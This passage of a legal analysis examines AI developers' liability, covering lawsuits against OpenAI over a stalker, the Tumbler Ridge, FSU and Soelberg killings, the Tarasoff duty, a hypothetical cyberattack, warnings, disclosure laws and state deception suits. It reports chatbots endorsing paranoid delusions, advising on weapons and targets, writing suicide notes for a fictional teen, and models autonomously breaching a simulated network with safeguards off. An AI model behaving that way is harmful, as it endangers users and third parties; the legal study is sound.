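Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the November email, unless OpenAI meant the user's release from custody, which a criminal court ordered that day. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing in May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. The temporary order was meant to prevent further harm and did not decide whether OpenAI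 was liable.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June after she described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI staff debated alerting the police but decided against it, and she later opened a second account.

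Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families have brought 37 claims against OpenAI in California (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Moon (2026) reported in September that British Columbia had also sued the company (*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

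If that allegation is true, people at OpenAI had looked at this user and thought she might be dangerous. OpenAI also says it identified an account associated with the Florida State University gunman shortly after his attack in April 2025 and gave information to law enforcement, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). So when staff discussed Van Rootselaar that June, the company already knew of a ChatGPT user who had committed a mass shooting.

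A person can describe gun violence without announcing a plan, and the public accounts of the June conversations do not mention a target. The plaintiffs must also show that a report to the police would have prevented an attack eight months later. They would need evidence of how the police would have responded and whether that response would have kept the attacker away from guns.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suits, and a less redacted version of its motion became public on 7 December. In the motion, the company says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about the newer versions and said she would use another AI model.

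The refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked. They also suggest that OpenAI's systems had many chances to notice a pattern, so the number of refusals before the June ban matters. The fall in her use is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT drove her to violence. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police in June, because the police could have acted on what staff already knew.

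Sam Altman wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The plaintiffs will probably quote him, but his regret does not show that the law required a different decision. Colin Doyle, a law professor quoted in LMU's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*, says the legal system "disfavors" making companies responsible for other people's independent actions.

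Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The move could also affect the legal outcome. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), a teenager suffered a brain injury when a friend crashed a car they had stolen from an unlocked garage. Canada's Supreme Court held that the garage owed him no duty, because foreseeing a theft did not amount to foreseeing that someone would drive the car dangerously. OpenAI could similarly argue that a user's writing about violence does not make it foreseeable that the user will commit it. The families could reply that OpenAI's staff had considered that the user might do so.

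On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations generally sealed, but she allowed narrow redactions and postponed deciding how to handle the complete logs. The ruling, covered in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), concerned public access, not OpenAI's responsibility.

### The Florida State University and Soelberg cases

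The Florida plaintiffs have less evidence that OpenAI knew about the user. Phoenix Ikner allegedly shot and killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. In *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a bystander hurt in the shooting alleges that ChatGPT discussed mass shootings with Ikner, identified his weapons and told him when the student union was busy. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported another survivor's suit in August.

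OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360). If nobody at the company had seen his conversations, this is a reasonable answer to the claim that it should have reported him. A company is generally considered to know what a user tells an employee, but courts have yet to settle whether it also knows what a user tells its chatbot. Mall's lawyers can still argue that reasonable monitoring would have detected the conversations.

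OpenAI's argument is less useful against Mall's claim that ChatGPT was badly designed. That claim requires only that OpenAI could foresee users like Ikner, not that it knew about him. Mall alleges that the company knew ChatGPT could give advice on crimes and weapons, the kind of danger red-team findings can document.

Some of her evidence postdates the April 2025 shooting. She quotes OpenAI's description of how it sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may refer imminent threats to the police, but OpenAI published that description in August 2025. She also cites March 2026 Stanford research on flattering chatbots. Neither source can show what OpenAI knew at the time of the shooting, although internal records might show that the review system already existed.

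In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court and alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking, Courthouse News reported. In a separate federal suit over Soelberg's death, his estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him.

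In April 2026, Judge Seeborg allowed this federal suit to proceed alongside the state case, without deciding whether OpenAI was liable (Daily Journal). OpenAI had relied on the Colorado River doctrine, under which a federal court occasionally stands aside for a similar case in state court.

The two estates face different problems. The bank must explain why Soelberg's crime does not end OpenAI's responsibility. Soelberg's estate faces the risk that a jury might assign him much of the fault because he killed his mother. The bank cites conversations that Soelberg posted on social media. They are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but they do not prove that anyone at OpenAI read them in time.

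Seeborg's distinction between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal) may matter less when the red-team finding is that a chatbot endorses paranoid delusions, because a user who believes his mother is plotting to kill him may endanger her as well as himself.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

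In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The duty came from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The court found that the campus police had no such relationship with the patient, Poddar, or his victim, Tarasoff, and owed her no duty.

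California has since narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not identified a victim. Under a later statute, therapists are generally liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable person.

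Courts in other states disagree about how far the duty goes. Washington's supreme court held in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) that the duty can protect foreseeable victims the patient never named as targets. A Florida appeal court refused to impose a *Tarasoff* duty on a psychiatrist in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a ruling unfavorable to the Florida State University plaintiffs.

Courts sometimes require people other than therapists to protect someone from violence, but usually because of a different relationship. For example, the California Supreme Court held in 2018 that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. That duty rests on the university's relationship with the victim, and the children in Tumbler Ridge had no comparable relationship with OpenAI.

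OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn. An article published by Lawfare argues that *Tarasoff* could extend to AI companies, but that the nature of the relationship and the reliability of the information should limit the duty. The best argument for extending it is that these companies invite people to confide in a chatbot, can review what they write and close their accounts. But an AI company has not examined the user, and many people write about violence because they are novelists, worried parents or just angry.

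The number of users also makes a broad duty difficult. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom will commit a serious attack this year. An automated system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. The system would produce about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would identify a real attacker. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false alarms and none of the correct flags, about one in twelve of the remaining flags would be correct.

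A company that reported every flag would send the police to many innocent people. A duty to report would be much easier to justify if it began when trained staff concluded that a user had made a credible threat against an identifiable person. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may be able to prove that staff thought the danger was credible, but they may have more trouble proving that there was an identifiable victim.

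*Tarasoff* fits Doe's case better because she identified herself to OpenAI. The duty is to protect, and although she did not need a warning about a man who was already harassing her, closing his account might have been a reasonable way to protect her.

### A cyberattack as a worked example

In a December 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

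Suppose criminals use one of these models two months later to hack a freight company and shut down its booking system for ten days. The company loses $20 million in business and sues OpenAI.

Foreseeability is probably the easiest part of the case to prove. The institute had publicly shown that the models could carry out this general kind of attack, and OpenAI itself had given both models its "Critical" cyber rating. The criminals' involvement would not necessarily end OpenAI's responsibility, because cyber safeguards are meant to prevent deliberate misuse by hackers.

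The report is less useful for proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI could answer that the public version had safeguards, which the institute had switched off. The freight company would need to show that the safeguards were too easy to get around, or that OpenAI ignored signs of an attack in the criminals' account activity.

The freight company would also have to establish that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. OpenAI would probably cite *Modisette*, in which the court held that Apple owed no duty to the victims of a driver who was using its phone. The freight company could reply that the phone only distracted the driver, whereas a model that breaks into a network on its own carries out much of the crime.

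#### Which model the attackers used

A hacking victim can often find traces of the attack without learning which AI system helped carry it out. The criminals may have used several models, someone else's account, or a downloaded model that leaves no logs at any company. A judge could order OpenAI to search its records for the freight company's name and network addresses, but that would help only if OpenAI had kept the relevant logs.

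California has occasionally relaxed the requirement to identify the maker of a harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), its supreme court let a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of it. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the drug her mother took. A court probably would not extend this rule to AI developers, because their models differ greatly in hacking capabilities and safeguards, whereas the DES companies had all used the same formula.

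#### Whether the attack would have happened anyway

Criminals broke into companies long before these models existed. The freight company must show that, more likely than not, this attack would have failed or never happened if OpenAI had taken proper care.

Statistics could help a plaintiff that has no direct evidence. Suppose two in every 100 similar companies would suffer a serious breach each year without the model's help, and five do with it available. Three of those five breaches are then due to the model, so the chance that it made the difference in a given case is 60%. If the number rises only from two to three, the chance is about 33%, which is too low. A plaintiff relying only on such figures needs the model to have more than doubled the risk. The biology trial's pooled estimate, that AI models made success about 1.4 times as likely, would give only 29% (1 − 1/1.4).

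These figures compare a world with the model to a world without it. If the freight company complains only about weak safeguards, it should compare the attack with what would have happened with stronger safeguards. OpenAI could also argue that the criminals would have switched to another company's model. The institute found that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to break into the same network, which would help rebut the claim that any model would have been good enough, but not that an equally capable rival was available.

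The criminals' messages to the model would be better evidence than any of these averages. The messages might show that the criminals had failed for weeks until the model found a way in, or that they already had a stolen password and used the model only to write a ransom note.

#### Purely economic loss

Even if the company proves all this, it may be unable to recover the $20 million. American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to the plaintiff or damage to its property.

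After a gas well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months in 2015 and 2016, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses could not recover lost income in negligence. Their losses were foreseeable, but the court saw no sensible way to decide how close to the leak a business had to be to recover. A cyberattack on a freight company can raise the same problem, because the company's customers, and their customers, might lose money too.

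Courts have made exceptions. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant could sue a contractor whose delays had disrupted its business, because the work was meant to benefit the restaurant. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's supreme court let employees sue their employer over financial losses after criminals stole personal data the employer had collected and stored carelessly. Both cases are easy to distinguish, because OpenAI was neither doing work meant to benefit the freight company nor storing its data.

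Strict product liability has a similar limit. The company might have a stronger claim if the attack had ruined machinery, but courts have not agreed on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. The EU's new product liability directive would not help either, because it compensates people rather than companies and does not cover data used for professional purposes.

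The economic-loss rule would not bar every victim's claim after such an attack. If the criminals had shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died because doctors could not see her allergy records, her family could seek damages for her death. They would still have to prove duty, carelessness and causation, but the institute's report would help them just as much to show that an attack was foreseeable.

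## Whether publishing a finding counts as a warning, and what developers must disclose

Someone injured by a chatbot can use a published finding to show that the developer knew of the danger. The developer may argue that the user could have known too. In the epilepsy case, the lab's paper had been free to read for eight months when the man fell. If the developer had described the same 14 failures in its own system card, it could also argue that it had disclosed the problem itself.

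A developer will rarely defeat an ordinary user's claim by arguing that publishing the finding was a warning. A warning has to reach the people in danger, and few of them look up research on a chatbot before asking it about their medication.

### What makes a warning adequate

An injured person can sue for failure to warn under negligence or strict product liability. Jurors usually decide whether a warning was adequate. They consider who was likely to see it, how clearly it described the danger, and whether it included instructions on what to do.

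Developers write system cards mainly for researchers, regulators and business customers. A card can run to well over a hundred pages and is on a different web page from the chatbot. The epilepsy failure would probably appear as part of a score for medical safety, and a patient would not learn from that score that the chatbot might argue against his treatment.

More detail can make a warning worse. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker severely burned in a propane fire argued that the labels on the gas cylinders should have said more. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument because each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". A developer could cite the case to defend a short notice in its app, but would have more trouble defending a system card, where a sentence about medication is easy to miss among chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

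The timing of a warning also matters. A line under the chat box saying that the chatbot makes mistakes would reach nearly every user, but it is too general to make anyone doubt a particular answer. A notice that suddenly stopping epilepsy medication can cause seizures, shown when a user talks about giving it up, would reach far fewer people but at a much more useful moment.

Parents don't see a notice that appears only in their child's conversation. They need to know about the danger before they allow the app. Megan Garcia said that knowing would have led her to keep her son off Character.AI. Once a child is using the app, parents also need to be told when something goes wrong. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the company alerts parents only if they have linked their account to the child's, and only in "limited situations".

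The plaintiff must also prove that a proper warning would have made a difference. Some states presume that people heed adequate warnings, so the company must show otherwise. Without that presumption, the man with epilepsy could struggle to prove this point. His doctor had probably told him to keep taking the pills, and the developer would ask why he would have listened to a notice on a screen.

### Obvious dangers and knowledgeable intermediaries

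A seller need not warn people about dangers that are obvious or that they already know. Everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, but a developer who relies on this describes the danger too broadly, since people can know that a chatbot gets facts wrong without expecting it to talk a patient out of treatment. A better argument would be that the man knew what could happen if he stopped his medication. The man could reply that he knew this but had no reason to suspect that the chatbot would make stopping sound sensible.

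In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician sued over a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to warn members of a trade about a danger they should have known from their training. A neurologist who used the epilepsy chatbot might have a weak failure-to-warn claim for the same reason.

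A system card works best as a warning to a business that builds on the model. The California Supreme Court held in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) that a supplier can leave it to a business customer to warn the people who use the final product, if the supplier warned the customer or had good reason to think it already knew about the danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the customer to give the warning. The defendant, which had supplied asbestos to a pipe maker, lost because the evidence did not establish that reliance.

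A pharmacy chain might build a medication reminder on the epilepsy developer's model. If the developer lists the 14 failures in the system card and the chain's engineers read it, the developer could reasonably expect them to add a filter or a notice. This would be much less reasonable to expect if the card mentioned only "unsafe medical advice", or if the developer could see that the chain had added nothing. It would also be hard to justify expecting this of a two-person business that had set up its chatbot in an afternoon.

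### Why a warning may not excuse the design

Roberto Martinez, a Texas mechanic, tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. The tyre exploded and injured him. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a verdict that the design was defective, because competitors already used a stronger inner edge that might have prevented the explosion.

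The court followed the Third Restatement, which says that a company should adopt a reasonable safer design instead of a warning that leaves much of the danger in place, because people miss, forget or ignore warnings. An obvious danger does not necessarily excuse a design either. In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), the California Supreme Court let a man sue over a power mower with an unguarded hole that anyone could see.

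In the earlier example, a filter with a burden of $1.5 million a year would have prevented 80% of $7 million in expected injuries. Suppose the developer displays a good warning instead. If 30% of users notice the warning and half of those act on it, it prevents 15% of the injuries and leaves $5.95 million in expected injuries. The filter would still prevent $4.76 million of that, about three times its burden, so a careful developer would add it.

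Warnings also work poorly for some of the users most at risk. A notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes is unlikely to change the mind of someone who already believes, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that his mother is poisoning him. For these users, the product's design matters much more than a warning. A warning is a better defence when nobody has found a good fix and the user can make a sensible choice about the remaining risk.

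### Warning users after release

Researchers often publish a finding after the model is in use. Section 10 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability covers dangers that come to light after a sale. A seller can be liable if a reasonable seller would have warned its customers at that point, which is the case when:

- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
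- it can identify the people to warn, and they probably do not know about the risk;
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on; and
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

States differ on whether they accept such a duty and how far it extends. The Michigan Supreme Court recognized one early, in *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959). GM had learned that the brakes on its 1953 Buicks could fail, and it told dealers to repair the cars that came in but did not tell the owners. One owner's brakes failed, and he took the car to a garage. An employee there forgot about the problem, drove the car and badly injured a mechanic. The court held that GM had a duty to warn promptly once it knew of the defect. A developer that told the pharmacy chain about the epilepsy failure, but told none of its own users, would be in a similar position.

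The conditions in section 10 fit a hosted chatbot well. The developer should have known of the risk from March, and it could have shown affected users a notice within days. The lab's publication would not have warned those users, because most patients do not read machine-learning papers, though heavy news coverage might have. Identifying them raises a privacy problem, because searching old conversations for people with epilepsy would mean going through their health information. A notice that appears when someone raises the subject avoids most of that problem.

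Updating the model would not necessarily end the duty to warn. If the developer had retrained the chatbot in April, people who had taken its advice in March might still have been off their medication. They would have needed a message saying that advice was wrong, and a searchable log would have been valuable to them.

Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller ordinarily has to recall a product only if the government orders it to, though a seller that starts a recall voluntarily is liable if it carries it out carelessly. California, by contrast, lets jurors find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a product it has learned is dangerous. A plaintiff could also argue that neither rule is needed for a hosted chatbot, because the developer supplies the model again in every conversation and so owes the ordinary duties each time. Warning users is much harder for the developer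 of a downloadable model, since it may not know who they are.

### What the disclosure laws require

Tort law mostly leaves developers to decide what to disclose and to defend the decision later. Three newer laws set out duties in advance.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
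| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in revenue, with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations | The same thresholds | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Published | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Mainly a summary of the training data |
| Reported to officials | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, without undue delay, and test documentation |
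| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an injured person sue under it? | No | No | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The report covers the model's capabilities, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The law therefore requires these developers to publish some red-team findings.

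Both state laws, however, mainly address catastrophes. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's law covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or doing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer could therefore meet every requirement in both states without mentioning that its chatbot tells people to stop taking their pills. A "critical safety incident" does include a loss of control that injures one person, but a developer would deny that bad advice is a loss of control.

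Legislators also softened both laws. A California State Assembly analysis lists late changes to SB 53, including an exception for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The original text of New York's RAISE Act, available in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The current limits are in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced the enforcement unit in November.

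The EU's AI Act covers smaller harms than California's law does. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, which include serious harm to one person's health. A developer might therefore have to report the man's broken back under the EU's rules, but probably not under California's. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise a first report within ten days of learning that their model was involved in a death. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, but not these duties.

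Few of the incident reports will warn users, because most go only to officials. California's are exempt from its public records law, as CalMatters notes, and New York's will be too. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would inform more governments but not the people using the model.

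### Using the disclosure laws in an injury case

None of the three laws gives an injured person a claim for compensation. California's lets the attorney general seek penalties, and New York's states that it creates no private right to sue. Plaintiffs may still cite a violation as negligence per se, but they ordinarily must show that they belong to the group the legislature wanted to protect and suffered the kind of harm it wanted to prevent. The man with epilepsy would probably fail both tests, because the legislatures were trying to prevent catastrophes.

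It is also hard to prove that a missing report caused an injury. If a developer failed to report a dangerous incident to California, someone hurt later would have to show that officials or customers would have acted on the report in time to help.

A developer's broken safety promise may be more useful to a plaintiff. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) lists failure to do so among the violations. Suppose a developer promised to withhold any model above a certain level of hacking ability, released one anyway, and criminals used it to shut down a hospital. If a patient died, the family could argue that the developer broke both its own rule and the law. Even if the judge rejected negligence per se, jurors could probably consider the violation as evidence of carelessness. A New York court might be more reluctant to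 allow this, because the state's legislature expressly ruled out private suits.

Plaintiffs can use the disclosures that developers are required by law to make, just as they can use a system card. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer that reported such a risk would struggle to argue that the resulting disaster was unforeseeable. But many reports will conclude that the risk is low, and developers will cite those in their defence.

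Plaintiffs can probably obtain the confidential reports too, because an exemption from public records law does not ordinarily stop them from demanding the developer's copy in discovery. Neither state act appears to keep the reports out of court, whereas the federal law on dangerous roads does keep certain records out.

Developers may argue that they had to disclose only what these laws require. *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993) gives them some support. A child became gravely ill after taking aspirin whose label warned of the danger only in English, which his mother could not read. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to add a Spanish warning, because regulators had required only English and were better placed to decide whether to require more. But the argument is weak in the epilepsy case, since SB 53 does not regulate what a chatbot should tell patients about their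 medication.

In Europe, a plaintiff could cite a breach of the AI Act to support a negligence claim under national law or the presumption of defect in the new product liability directive. Breaching the duty to test a model and reduce its risks looks relevant to that presumption, though filing paperwork late probably isn't.

California does let people sue for damages if they are injured by a violation of a narrower law, SB 243, which covers companion chatbots and also took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Who can sue could depend on whether general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT count as companion chatbots.

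### Whether Congress might override the states

Congress could displace some of this law, and members of both houses have drafted bills to do so. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year ban on certain state AI laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the ban would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", and the bill would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks. A Senate draft reported in September would create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

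SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious targets of the House draft. Ordinary negligence law might survive because it isn't specific to AI, but much would depend on the final wording. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a smoker's family sued cigarette companies despite a federal law that barred states from imposing their own health requirements on cigarette advertising. The Supreme Court treated some tort claims as such requirements, so the law blocked claims that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. It did not block claims that the company had lied.

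### The states' deception suits

State attorneys general are already bringing deception claims against OpenAI, alleging that the company told the public ChatGPT was safe while it knew of serious dangers. A state can win such a claim without showing that OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care or that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Under the state's consumer protection law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. In its complaint, Florida objects to OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It also objects to advertisements that present ChatGPT as able to run a 2,000-acre farm or help manage people's healthcare, without mentioning that ChatGPT can be wrong.

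Florida contrasts these claims with a long list of published findings. In one, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and reported that ChatGPT typically followed a brief warning with detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. ChatGPT also wrote three suicide notes for a fictional thirteen-year-old. In another, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. Clark's figure covers several chatbots, so it is not a failure rate for ChatGPT.

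According to Florida's complaint, a medical study found that people using AI got diagnoses wrong about as often as people diagnosing themselves. This is weak evidence that the AI made anyone worse off, which an injured patient would have to prove. It is much better evidence against advertising that encourages people to trust ChatGPT with their health.

The publication date also matters less here, because a finding published after Adam Raine's death can still be evidence of what OpenAI knew when it ran an advertisement in 2026.

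Florida's best evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger may be the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that, when given unsafe input, the model might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". OpenAI could answer that it did not hide a danger it had published. But a parent who saw the claim about keeping teens safe was unlikely to look for a qualification in a technical report, and consumer protection law generally does not let a company correct a misleading headline in small print. The report therefore seems to help Florida prove knowledge more than it helps OpenAI prove disclosure.

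A company's knowledge also affects the penalty. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the penalty for misleading 100,000 customers could reach $1 billion. The state also sued for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, so OpenAI's knowledge would matter to those claims even if the deception claim failed.

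Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits share lawyers and long passages of text, and mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa's includes a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

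Six of the eight had already written to Altman about the breach. The letter, dated 3 August and signed by the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), accused OpenAI of releasing an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". After that, OpenAI could hardly claim to be unaware of the states' concerns about its agents, though the letter does not prove they were justified.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity,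 and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

The protections are relevant because a claim that ChatGPT "helps" keep teenagers safe may be true even if some come to harm. OpenAI can also argue that general statements about its commitment to safety are too vague to deceive anyone. The averages help OpenAI less, because an average of 15 minutes is compatible with a few teenagers spending hours a day in conversation, as Adam Raine allegedly did. The states say OpenAI should have told parents about those teenagers.

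The states could win without the people who were hurt receiving any compensation. Florida's consumer protection law does not cover claims for personal injury or death, so a bereaved family there would still have to sue for negligence or a defective product. The family might benefit from the documents the state obtained and from any court order requiring OpenAI to describe the risks more plainly.
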